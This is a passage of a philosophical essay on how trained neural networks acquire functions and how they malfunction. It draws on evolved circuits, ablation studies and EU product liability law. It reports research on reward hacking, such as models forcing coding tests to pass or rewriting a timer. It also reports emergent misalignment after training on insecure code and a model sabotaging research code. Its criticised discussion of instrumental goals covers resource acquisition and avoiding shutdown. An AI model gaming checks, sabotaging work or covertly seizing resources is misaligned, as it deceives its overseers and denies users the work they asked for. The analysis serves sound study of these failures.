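In a newborn mammal, for example, several nerve cells connect to the same muscle fibre. They compete, and within a few weeks all but one have withdrawn. Learning by trial and reward can work similarly. A cat shut in a box with a lever scratches, bites and pushes at random until it happens to press the lever and gets out. After many repetitions, it presses the lever at once and no longer makes the other movements. On Garson's theory, pressing the lever now has the function of opening the box, although that function came from neither evolution nor design.

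The condition about mutual influence keeps the theory from assigning functions too widely. Hard stones on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist the waves better, but nobody thinks that a stone's hardness has the function of resisting waves. Garson can exclude this case because one stone's survival makes no difference to whether another survives, so the stones aren't a population in his sense.

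### Eaton and Artiga on artifacts

Eaton applies the selected-effects theory to artifacts. She argues that a maker's goals are in the maker's mind, and that transferring them to a lifeless object would take something like magic. Makers can also be wrong about what their inventions will be for. Thomas Edison expected people to use his phonograph to take dictation, play talking books for the blind and record the last words of the dying, and he resisted its use for music.

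Current use does not determine an artifact's function either. According to a survey that Eaton cites, only about one paper clip in ten ever holds papers together, and three in ten get lost. Most fire extinguishers never put out a fire. She concludes that an artifact's function is the effect for which people selected things of its type. People try different versions, keep those that best meet their needs and have more of them made. The function can change while the shape stays the same. Breeders originally favoured the Basset Hound's long ears because they trap scent near the ground, but now favour them because people find them cute.

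Her complaint about magic seems unfair. A ring can be a wedding present because of the giver's intention, even though that intention isn't in the gold, and a hammer's function could depend on its maker's intention in the same way. The history of selection isn't inside the object either. Her better argument is that the phonograph's later history explains its later design, since manufacturers changed the discs, arms and motors to suit people who wanted music.

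Breeders and inventors usually produce new variants with something in mind, whereas mutations are random. Eaton doesn't think this difference is decisive. Planned variants are more likely to succeed, which makes the process faster, but it's still selection. If she is right, training can't be ruled out as a source of functions just because it changes weights in a useful direction.

Artiga combines the emphasis that selection theories place on history with the maker's intention. On his theory, an effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if people have reproduced things of that type partly because they had the effect, and somebody with control over the object designed it, made it or intended to use it for that effect. Either condition alone is enough for a marginal function. The second condition requires control, so someone with none over the Eiffel Tower can't give it the function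 of a bird's nest just by deciding that it has that function. Artiga doesn't require competition between variants. In his example, an umbrella would have the function of keeping off rain even if it were the only model ever made, as long as people kept making it for that reason.

A chatbot that a company has copied to thousands of computers easily meets both of Artiga's conditions. The estimator inside it meets at most the one about reproduction. When the company copies the file of weights, it also copies the estimator, partly because the model gets sums right. That would give the estimator a marginal function, acquired through copying rather than training. Until a newly trained model is copied, its estimator would have no function, because Artiga holds that the first example of a new kind has none unless somebody intends one.

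This result is a little strange, since copying a file doesn't change how the estimator got there or what it does. The company also may not copy the model because of this part. If it would have released the model even with slightly worse arithmetic, the estimator may have been copied just because it was in the model, as the persona-like parts were. Training seems more likely to explain why this part exists.

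### Whether gradient descent is selection

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection doesn't need a population. His example, adapted from Richard Dawkins and Neander, is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter, which opens on one particular phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second can expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the lock should open within about ten minutes. There is no population in this example, because there is only one lock and nobody copies it.

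Arthur calls a process cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

1. The features of a system vary randomly over time.
2. Some states of the system last longer than others.
3. A state lasts about as long as the states shortly before it, so that progress isn't lost at once.

Natural selection meets these conditions, and Arthur thinks that stochastic gradient descent does too. The features are the weights, which vary because each step uses a random batch of examples. States near the best one last longer than states far from it because their gradients are smaller, so they change more slowly. The small learning rate provides the continuity. Arthur anticipates the objection that the gradient biases the variation, and replies that allowing biased search does little harm, since breeders also control how their animals vary. He says he included the case mostly to stimulate ideas.

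The reply deals with the bias, but other difficulties remain. The van network described earlier trained on the same trip at every step, so chance played no part, and the process fails the first condition. Yet its weights reached useful values by the same rule that trains a language model. If only one of the two processes counts as selection, the distinction has little to do with why the weights are useful. Persistence is also a poor guide to usefulness, because a weight that has no effect on the output has a gradient of zero and can last as long as one that training has adjusted perfectly.

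The more serious difficulty is that gradient descent doesn't try anything out. An evolutionary algorithm, which is a search procedure modelled on natural selection, would train the van network by making several altered copies and testing each. Starting from weights of 1 and 0.5, which gave a loss of 6.25, it might produce these:

| Candidate | Distance weight | Traffic-light weight | Estimate (minutes) | Loss |
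|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.61 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 7.29 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 5.76 |

The algorithm would keep A, discard B and C, and make altered copies of A. Gradient descent instead calculates from the original network that both weights should rise, and moves them straight to 1.5 and 0.75 without creating any rival networks. Breeding isn't a precedent for this, because however carefully breeders plan a cross, they still have to raise the offspring and see how they turn out.

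A defender of selection could look for rivals inside the network instead. The distance weight would have risen to 2.25 if it alone had been free to change, and the traffic-light weight would have risen to 3, but training both together stops them at 2 and 1. Each weight removes some of the error and leaves less for the other to remove, which resembles Garson's condition that the members of a population affect one another's chances. But both weights grow and the network needs both, whereas the nerve endings on a muscle fibre are alternatives to one another. In a deep network, a weight may be useless unless several others have suitable values, so the parts often depend on each other more than they compete.

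Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, instead describes the random starting weights as a large stock of variation in which gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. On this view, no new variation arises later, which Erden thinks is why a network that learns a new task tends to lose its ability at an old one. Some experiments fit this view. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin reported that small image-recognition networks contained much smaller ones, often less than a fifth of the size. These smaller networks matched the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their original random weights, but did worse when trained from new random weights.

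But if Erden is right, Arthur shouldn't count training as cumulative selection. Arthur excludes processes that only filter what is already there, such as pouring beads through finer and finer meshes until only the smallest reach the bottom. Their reasons for calling training selection are incompatible, because Arthur thinks it keeps producing variation and Erden thinks it doesn't. The van network supports neither view very well, since its final weights weren't present at the start and didn't arise by chance.

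Reinforcement learning comes closer to Garson's cat, because the model produces several answers and training favours those that score well. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, one answer gains at the expense of others. The mathematics can even be the same. Suppose a toy model chooses between two answers, of which the better earns s more reward, and gives the better one with probability p. Under a version of the update rule called natural policy gradient, p rises at the rate

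s × p × (1 − p)

Arthur uses this equation for a trait spreading through a population, where p is the share of individuals with the trait and s is its advantage. Both processes start slowly, speed up, and then slow down as the better variant takes over. However, the variants in reinforcement learning are answers. Training computes the change to the weights instead of trying out different changes, so it could give a function to a way of answering more easily than to the internal part that produces it.

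| Process | What varies | Are alternatives tried? | Does one gain at another's expense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Organisms | Yes | Usually |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Candidate designs | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent on fixed text | One set of weights | No | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing which trained network to release | Finished networks | Yes | Yes |

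On a strict reading of Garson's conditions, ordinary gradient descent probably isn't selection. But it shares what makes selection explanatory, which is that a thing's effects help to explain why it is there. Training strengthens a path in the network if doing so would improve the network's predictions, so we can explain why the path is strong by citing what it does. Garson required a population to exclude beach stones, but a stone's hardness existed before the waves came and merely lasts, while the effects of a path in the network help to build it.

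Even this parallel fails at the start, because a weight of zero contributes nothing to the output but can still have a gradient. Its first increase then depends on the effect it would have, not on any effect it has had. After that, past contributions and further strengthening usually go together. It seems reasonable to say that training can give a part something very like a selected-effects function, as long as one doesn't infer that the part was selected over alternatives.

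### A chip and an antenna that evolved

Evolutionary algorithms avoid the problem of missing rivals, and engineers have used them to make physical devices whose parts nobody designed. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on a reconfigurable chip, which contains a grid of small cells. Software can set what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes input from. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, whose settings took 1,800 bits.

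The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, ideally by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, and the waves the circuit had to distinguish last about a hundred thousand times longer.

He began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each into the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings were offspring, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents. Each offspring averaged about 2.7 random changes, and many combined pieces of two parents. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations took between two and three weeks.

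The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 it distinguished the tones, apart from some rapid flickering, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. An earlier attempt had failed because its scoring checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise the score.

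Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the wiring and removed everything with no connection to the output, which left about half the circuit. He also had a program pick cells at random and hold their outputs constant, releasing a cell only if performance dropped. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to remain free.

Some of those 32 had no path to the output. Holding one of them at a constant value severely damaged the circuit, even though no other cell received its output. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers intended the cells to interact only through the wires, and a careful engineer would have treated any other influence as a fault. The evolutionary algorithm scored only the output, so it kept whatever worked. These cells therefore have causal roles that the designers never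 gave them, and the selection history is a reason to call those roles functions.

The antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites came from a similar search. Designing antennas by hand takes a lot of time and specialist knowledge, as Hornby, Globus and colleagues point out. Hornby, Lohn and Linden instead used two evolutionary algorithms, one that represented an antenna as a branching set of construction steps and another that represented it as a list of numbers. The team built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. The comparison is more informative than most because, as Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) explain in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, they were fortunate to work in parallel with a group that used traditional methods.

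The satellites' planned orbit then changed, which changed what the antenna had to do. NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the team needed to make only minimal changes to the algorithms, mostly to how they scored designs. Within a month, according to Tech Briefs, the team had evolved two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. NASA approved one of the antennas, and it launched with the three satellites on 22 March 2006.

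An antenna like this is simple enough to measure completely, yet no engineer chose its exact shape. It has that shape because antennas with similar shapes scored well. The change of orbit shows that a selected effect can stop being useful even when the object stays the same. The search had fitted the first two antennas to requirements that the mission then dropped. An engineer could examine one of them and work out how it radiates, but would need the old scoring rule to know what the search had selected it for.

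People also judged the finished antenna and approved it for the mission. The whole antenna was a paradigm case by Artiga's standard, because somebody intended it to carry the satellites' signals and the flight versions reproduced a design that had worked in tests. Thompson's unconnected cells had only their history of selection, since neither he nor the chip's manufacturer intended them to work as they did.

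### What ablation can establish

Thompson was performing an ablation when he fixed cells at constant values. Researchers do the same with a trained network by setting a part's activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, so that the activations no longer carry information about the current input. They then measure what the network can still do. If disabling the estimator makes Claude worse at sums but not at French, and disabling other parts of similar size barely affects its sums, that is good evidence that the estimator contributes to adding.

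Ablation can miss a part's contribution. Some of the cells in one corner of Thompson's chip had so little influence that the program detected no harm when it held any one of them constant, but holding them all constant did noticeable harm. Thompson had to watch the output himself for minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. If two parts of a network do the same job, disabling either one alone may also have no visible effect.

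The opposite mistake is to infer too much from the damage. In 1961, the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but this doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling. Similarly, ablating a part that doesn't do addition might still make a network fail at sums, because the part passes on the digits or because the ablation produces unusual activations that other parts can't process correctly. So a causal-role claim needs an account of what the part contributes, and ablation is one test of that account. For the network that adds modulo 113, for example, the researchers had a formula for what each frequency should contribute before removing any frequencies.

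Ablating a finished network can't show why a part is there. The loose nut passes the test perfectly well, since the engine runs worse without it. To support a selected-effects claim about the estimator, researchers would need evidence from training:

1. They would save copies of the weights at many stages and find out when the estimator first appeared.
2. They would disable it in each copy and measure how much it was already helping, and with which texts.
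3. They would calculate which training examples pushed its weights up.
4. They would train another network without those examples and check whether a similar part still formed.

Studying the finished model might not reveal what a part was selected to do. Suppose the estimator's weights grew mainly because the model had to predict years in history books from an earlier date and a number of years. If someone now uses the model to add up a shopping bill, ablation would correctly show that the estimator helps. But its selected effect would concern dates, and helping with the bill would be a later use, just as looking cute was a later use of the Basset Hound's ears.

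### Where role and history come apart

A part can keep its form after it has stopped being useful. Suppose the delivery firm in the earlier example gives up city work and retrains its network on motorway trips with no traffic lights. The gradient for the traffic-light weight is twice the error times the number of lights. Since the number of lights is now always zero, the weight stays at 1 however long training continues. Disabling the weight changes none of the firm's estimates, so it has no causal role in estimating motorway trips. Its value is still 1 because that value once improved the estimates for trips with lights.

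Whether the traffic-light weight still has a function depends on how recent the relevant history must be. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that only recent selection counts, so he would say that a vestigial organ has lost its old function. On his view, the weight would have lost its function too, because the motorway data do nothing to maintain it. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks such leftover weights towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.1, the weight would lose 0.5% of its value at each step and halve in about 138 steps. A weight that stays large under weight decay usually does so because the training examples keep pushing it back up, which is good evidence of a function even by Godfrey-Smith's standard.

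Some of the 68 cells that Thompson could hold constant without harming the circuit's performance may be leftovers of the same kind. The circuits' method changed more than once as they evolved, and around generation 1,400 they lost a neat response to the lower tone that earlier circuits had developed. A cell that no longer matters may have mattered to an earlier method, or it may have been inherited without ever doing anything. The final circuit looks the same either way, so one would have to test its ancestors to find out which happened.

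By-products are the opposite case, because they have a causal role that doesn't explain why training strengthened the parts involved. The persona-like parts, for example, help cause toxic replies on many subjects. But if training only on bad advice about cars strengthened these parts, their effect on replies about other subjects can't be the reason. Training probably strengthened them because they made the bad advice about cars more probable. Toxic replies on other subjects would then be a by-product, roughly as thumping is a by-product of the heart's pumping.

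Beth Preston accepts both kinds of function for artifacts. Artiga objects that this duplicates functions needlessly, because a hammer then has two functions with the same content, driving nails. The duplication adds nothing for hammers, but in a trained network the two functions can differ, as they do for the traffic-light weight and the persona-like parts. Someone who wants to remove a part needs to know its causal role to predict what the network will lose, and its history to judge whether further training on the same data is likely to bring the part back.

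## When a trained network misbehaves: malfunction, side effect or working as trained

A car that won't start is still for driving, and people take it to a garage because it doesn't do what it is supposed to do. A theory of function has to allow for the difference between what a thing is for and what it can do at the moment. If the two were the same, the car would have lost its function when it broke down, and nothing would be wrong with it.

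Causal-role functions run into this difficulty. On Cummins's definition, a part has the function of pumping only if it can pump, so a seized fuel pump has no function that it is failing to perform. The selected-effects theory accounts for malfunction better, because it bases function on history, and a heart's history stays the same when the heart stops. *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) describes a similar problem in Basic Formal Ontology, a standard set of categories for organising scientific data. The ontology classes a function as a disposition, which an object has because of its physical makeup. But fuel on the ignition plug takes away a car's disposition to start, so on this view it would take away the function too.

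Jansen avoids the problem by treating function and disposition as separate. On his definition, a car has a malfunction if it has the function of starting but wouldn't start if someone tried. It is malfunctioning only when someone does try and it fails. A car with a wet spark plug can therefore have a malfunction all night in the garage but not be malfunctioning until someone tries to start it in the morning.

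The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker counts a failure as a malfunction only if a competent person is trying to use an artifact for its intended function, under conditions that its designers planned for. A car that won't move because it is chained to a block of concrete is not malfunctioning. Her test is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its developers can't list in advance all the conditions in which people will use it.

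### Why software doesn't wear out

Toyoshima and Jansen leave software aside, but Floridi, Fresco and Primiero discuss it in *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), where they distinguish two ways an artifact can go wrong. An individual artifact dysfunctions when it sometimes or always fails to do what it is supposed to do, like a kettle with a burnt-out element. It misfunctions when it has unintended and unwanted effects, even if it does its job, like a kettle that boils the water but gives its owner an electric shock.

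"On Malfunctioning Software" argues that software can misfunction in a limited sense, by having unintended side effects, but can't dysfunction, which means failing to do what it was designed to do. A kettle can dysfunction because a manufacturing flaw or wear can make it fall short of a design that other kettles meet. A program doesn't wear out, and its copies are all alike. If a tax calculator applies the wrong rate, every copy does the same, so the mistake is in the design, which each copy follows correctly. When only one copy goes wrong, the cause is usually a damaged file or a faulty computer.

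The point about copies also applies to trained networks, since running a network a million times doesn't wear down its weights. A network can seem to wear out when the conditions it was trained on change. If the city made every red light last longer, the delivery van network's estimates would get worse even though its weights hadn't changed.

The point about design is harder to apply to a trained network. An engineer can compare the tax calculator with its specification and find the line where they differ. Developers can do this for the programs that train and run a network, but no specification gives the correct value of a weight. So if a network misbehaves, they can't trace the fault to weights that depart from a design.

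It is also unclear what a network is a copy of. The two van networks described earlier had the same architecture, data and training objective, yet their estimates for a long road without lights differ widely. If each file of weights is its own design, neither network can dysfunction. But if the design is the recipe that produced both, one of them can be a poor result of a good recipe. Developers who discard a disappointing training run and repeat it with a new random start are treating the recipe as the design. The argument that software can't dysfunction therefore holds for copies of a finished network, but not clearly for the different networks that one recipe produces.

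### Three standards

Since the weights have no design of their own, people have to judge a network's behaviour by something else. They use at least three standards, often without specifying which:

- **The developer's intention** is what the people who made the network wanted it to do.
- **The training objective** is what training actually rewarded, whether or not anyone wanted it.
- **The use plan** is what the developer or seller told users they could achieve with the network, and how.

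All three standards usually lead to the same conclusion. If a model adds up a restaurant bill wrongly, its developers didn't want that, a wrong digit would have scored badly in training, and the customer doesn't get what the company promised. The cases that follow are harder because the standards conflict or one of them doesn't settle the question.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network give a wrong answer, often an ordinary input altered in ways people can't see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a photograph of a panda that a network labelled as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after researchers changed the pixels very slightly. Other researchers printed a pattern on a pair of glasses. When a man wore them, face-recognition software identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the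 time.

These errors look like malfunctions, and researchers first blamed them on accidental quirks each network had picked up from its training photographs. But an image made to fool one network often fools others too, even into giving the same wrong label, which would be surprising if each network had its own quirks.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, altered it invisibly until a network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs. It classified about 63% of them correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would get 10%. The invisible changes must therefore have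 contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats.

Conversely, when they removed such patterns from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Buckner notes that several groups then examined the work, and that even the initially sceptical ones replicated and extended it.

Buckner concludes that at least some adversarial errors come from patterns that are useful for prediction. He doesn't think this makes the patterns real features of cats. They might instead be artifacts in the signal-processing sense, by-products of how a system handles its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light was, but nothing in the scene had that shape. Whether something counts as an artifact in this sense also depends on one's purpose. The lens flares in one *Star Trek* film weren't flaws, because the director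 wanted them.

Buckner suggests checking whether a pattern appears in networks built in very different ways, and whether changing the pattern changes anything in the world. If chemists could use a pattern that a network found in proteins to make a protein fold in a particular way, the pattern would probably not be a mere by-product.

His argument explains why the network relies on the pattern, but it doesn't make "gibbon" a correct label. He points out that many adversarial images are artificial, so there is often no fact about what they show. That is fair for computer-generated nonsense images, but the altered photograph began as a picture of a panda, so "panda" is the right answer for anyone who wants to know what was in front of the camera.

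The network is working as trained, because the pattern helped reduce its error on the training photographs. Judged by what the developers intended, it fails, since they wanted the label a person would give. Judged by the use plan, whether it has malfunctioned depends on the product. The plan for an app that sorts holiday photographs doesn't cover pictures that someone has altered to make the app mislabel them. But a company that sells face recognition for door locks has to expect such attempts, so its plan should cover them.

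### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) document a case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They were training a language model to write code and rewarded it when the code passed a set of tests. The model began to write code that made the program quit early and report success before all the tests had run, which the scoring software counted as a pass. It also wrote code that caused the tests to be skipped.

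Training would favour such tricks because they earn more reward on average. Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem pass 30% of the time and a pass earns a reward of 1. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 on average, while quitting early earns 1 every time. Once the model has produced the trick by chance, training makes it more probable, just as it would for a better way of solving the problem.

The model did very well on its training objective, but it didn't do what the developers intended, and it would have failed any customer who had asked for a working program. Unlike the panda case, this one also involves an identifiable mistake in the scoring software, which people wrote and presumably intended to count only programs that had really passed. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero's analysis fits that software well, because the software carried out a flawed design. So saying that the model was working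 as trained doesn't excuse the result, but it does direct attention to the scoring.

The same kind of behaviour can appear after training, when the model no longer receives any reward. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the research organisation METR reported on tests of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already released. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked, and in under 1% of attempts at a larger, more varied set. In one task, o3 was supposed to speed up a program but instead rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result. METR couldn't see what OpenAI had rewarded during training, so it couldn't judge this behaviour by the training objective, but it could judge it by the task, because rewriting the timer doesn't speed up the program.

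### Training on insecure code

Some misbehaviour has no obvious connection to anything that training rewarded. The best-known example is the insecure-code experiment mentioned earlier. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The exchanges contained nothing about violence, politics or AI. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers.

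On eight questions the team had selected, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example by recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%. The effect is real but inconsistent, and most of the model's answers were still acceptable.

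The control experiments are more informative than the headline figure:

| Training data | Hostile answers to unrelated questions? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no reason given | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a computer security class | Almost none |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger phrase | Yes, but mainly when the phrase is present |

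The security class version kept the assistant's code the same and changed only the user's request, so that the insecure code was an honest answer. So learning to write insecure code didn't by itself make the model hostile. That depended on whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving someone.

The van networks are a simple model of what may have happened. A language model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged would fit the 6,000 examples, and so would one that is malicious in general, because every example is a conversation in which the assistant writes insecure code. Training produced something between the two, and nobody knew beforehand what the result would be.

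In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network. They found the persona-like parts described earlier by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of recurring patterns. The part with the strongest influence also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Amplifying it in the original model produced hostile answers, and suppressing it in a retrained model made them rarer.

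This suggests that none of the internal parts had stopped doing its job. A model that has to predict novels and court reports needs some way to represent villains, and this part probably formed because it helped with that. If so, it has the selected-effects function of producing villainous text where the context calls for it, and it still does. The retraining strengthened the part so much that it affected conversations where nobody wanted a villain. This is a misfunction in Floridi, Fresco and Primiero's sense, since the model still writes code but also has an unwanted effect.

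Reward hacking can have the same broad effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways, including trying to sabotage research code. When the researchers repeated the training with one extra line of instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Permission had similarly reduced the side effects in the security class experiment.

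| Case | Developer's intention | Training objective | Use plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total for a restaurant bill | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Altered panda labelled "gibbon" | Failure | Working as trained | Outside the plan for a photo app, but a comparable error is a failure in a security product |
| Program that quits before the tests have run | Failure | Working as trained | Failure |
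| Hostile answers after training on insecure code | Unwanted side effect | No verdict, because the examples had no such conversations | Failure in anything sold as a general assistant |

The training objective is the most lenient standard in these cases because training tends to remove behaviour that scores badly. The misbehaviour that remains in a well-trained network has often either scored well or never been scored. The objective helps explain why a network misbehaves, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether the network is good enough to use, because it leaves out whatever the developers forgot to measure.

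### Whether instrumental goals are failures

An instrumental goal is one a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Examples include acquiring money or computing power and avoiding being switched off. Many researchers expect advanced AI systems to develop such goals, and most treat them as faults to prevent. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) argues that they are ordinary features of complex artifacts, which would remove this whole class of worrying behaviour from the table.

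Fourie starts from Aristotle's view that an artifact's purpose comes from outside it. Developers and users impose an end on an AI system through design, training and deployment. Fourie then applies Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is necessity relative to an end. Anyone who wants a house, for example, needs something like bricks and beams. Likewise, if training rewards long-term planning and the system operates where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary for the system's end, even though no designer asked for it. "This is not a malfunction," Fourie writes. He adds that other instrumental goals may arise by accident, when the training data, a user's request and the surroundings combine in a way nobody foresaw. He thinks developers should manage both kinds of goal by limiting what systems can do, since they can't eliminate them as they would a software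 bug.

The argument is right that such behaviour needn't come from a broken part, but it attributes too much to necessity. Suppose a planning system has to get 300 parcels delivered a day, each van can deliver 100, and the depot has two. A third van is hypothetically necessary. The system could ask the manager for one, report that it can't meet the target, or secretly change another depot's bookings. Only the last is the kind of behaviour that worries people, and delivering the parcels doesn't require it.

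A feature can also follow from an artifact's structure and still be a failure. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted itself apart in the wind in 1940, largely because of the shape of its deck, and engineers count that as a failure. Fourie himself writes that an artifact can malfunction relative to its makers' intention while operating according to its actual structure. His claim that instrumental goals are not malfunctions therefore holds by the standard of the imposed end, but not necessarily by the standard of what the makers intended.

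Fourie doesn't test his two categories on experiments, and he acknowledges that evidence about instrumental goals is limited. The experiments above test the categories only indirectly, since they are about misbehaviour in general, but their results don't fit them well. Quitting before the tests ran wasn't necessary for earning the reward, since a correct program would also have earned it. Hostility wasn't necessary for writing insecure code either, because the models in the security class experiment wrote such code without becoming hostile. Yet the hostility wasn't a one-off accident, since other teams have produced similar effects with other models and other kinds of bad advice. Much of what goes wrong in networks seems to be a regular by-product of training that the objective permits but doesn't require. Developers have a better chance of preventing such by-products than Fourie's argument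 implies, as the one-line instruction in Anthropic's experiment shows. His own proposal to shorten the period over which systems plan would also remove some instrumental goals rather than just manage them.

### How product liability law decides

Courts have to settle on one standard, and the European Union recently revised its standard for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for the harm that defective products cause, even if nobody was careless. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop and supply it outside commercial activity.

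The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the Official Journal text reproduced by Lexaris. The 1985 law still covers earlier products, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can make an old product count as new. EU countries must write the directive into their own law by that date. The law firm Matheson reported on 4 December, in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that British law should also treat software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

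Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. This standard draws on two of the three above but matches none of them. Courts have to consider the product's intended purpose, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some kinds of misuse. But a company can't avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. Article 7's list of circumstances doesn't include what training rewarded, so "it was working as trained" would be a weak defence.

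The directive covers safety, not fitness for use. A program that quits before its tests may be a bad product, but it usually wouldn't count as defective unless it led to an injury, damaged someone's property or destroyed their personal files. A customer who lost only money would have to rely on other law, such as contract law. A medically recognised psychological injury caused by a chatbot's hostile advice could count as damage. If an attacker used an adversarial example to exploit a weakness that made a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the attacker's part in the harm wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

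The directive also holds a company responsible for any resulting harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. That passage is mainly about products that keep learning after release, while the weights of most language models stay fixed until the developer replaces them. But the directive's general test of expected safety doesn't depend on when the behaviour arose, so it also covers unexpected behaviour that was already in the weights at release.

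The injured person normally has to prove the defect and that it caused the damage. When technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, they need to show only that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The court should then presume it, though the manufacturer can contest the presumption. One example in the directive is a case where proving the link would mean explaining the inner workings of an AI system. For an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, the court should presume a defect whether or not proof is difficult.

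A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while it controlled the product. Showing that it didn't know about the defect is not enough. EU countries may restrict this defence for particular types of product. The defence could matter a great deal for trained networks, because their developers can't find a fault by reading the weights and no set of tests covers every request. But as researchers get better at finding harmful internal parts before release, manufacturers will find the defence harder to prove.

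## Whether being grown is a reason to use the methods of natural science

Biologists who want to know how a wheat plant makes grain have to experiment on it, because nobody can look up its plans. If neural networks are also grown, experiments seem the right way to look for harmful parts in them too. In 2016 Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist who studies what individual units respond to, told Aaron Bornstein of Nautilus that he was trying to understand networks "in the way we understand animals, or maybe even humans."

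Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Trained networks are grown.
2. People have to discover how a grown thing works, because nobody designed its workings.
3. Discovering how things work is the business of natural science.
4. So researchers should study trained networks by the methods of natural science rather than those of engineering.

Roughly speaking, natural scientists start with something that already exists, observe it, interfere with it, and look for explanations that also cover other things of its kind. Engineers start with a requirement, build something to meet it, test whether it does, and change it if it doesn't.

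The claim that networks are grown is acceptable if it means only that nobody wrote the weights or planned most of the internal parts, but the rest of the argument is weaker.

### Made things that people study by experiment

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) for a separate science of artificial things, which he described as things that people put together, often without full forethought. He counted corn and cattle among them, so he would probably have seen no contradiction in calling a network both grown and artificial. One of his examples was the time-sharing system, which lets many people use one computer at once. Engineers had designed every part of the early systems but could not predict from theory how a system would perform with many users, so they built some and observed them.

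In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Simon called each new machine or program an experiment, a way of putting a question to nature. They compared computer science with astronomy, economics and geology.

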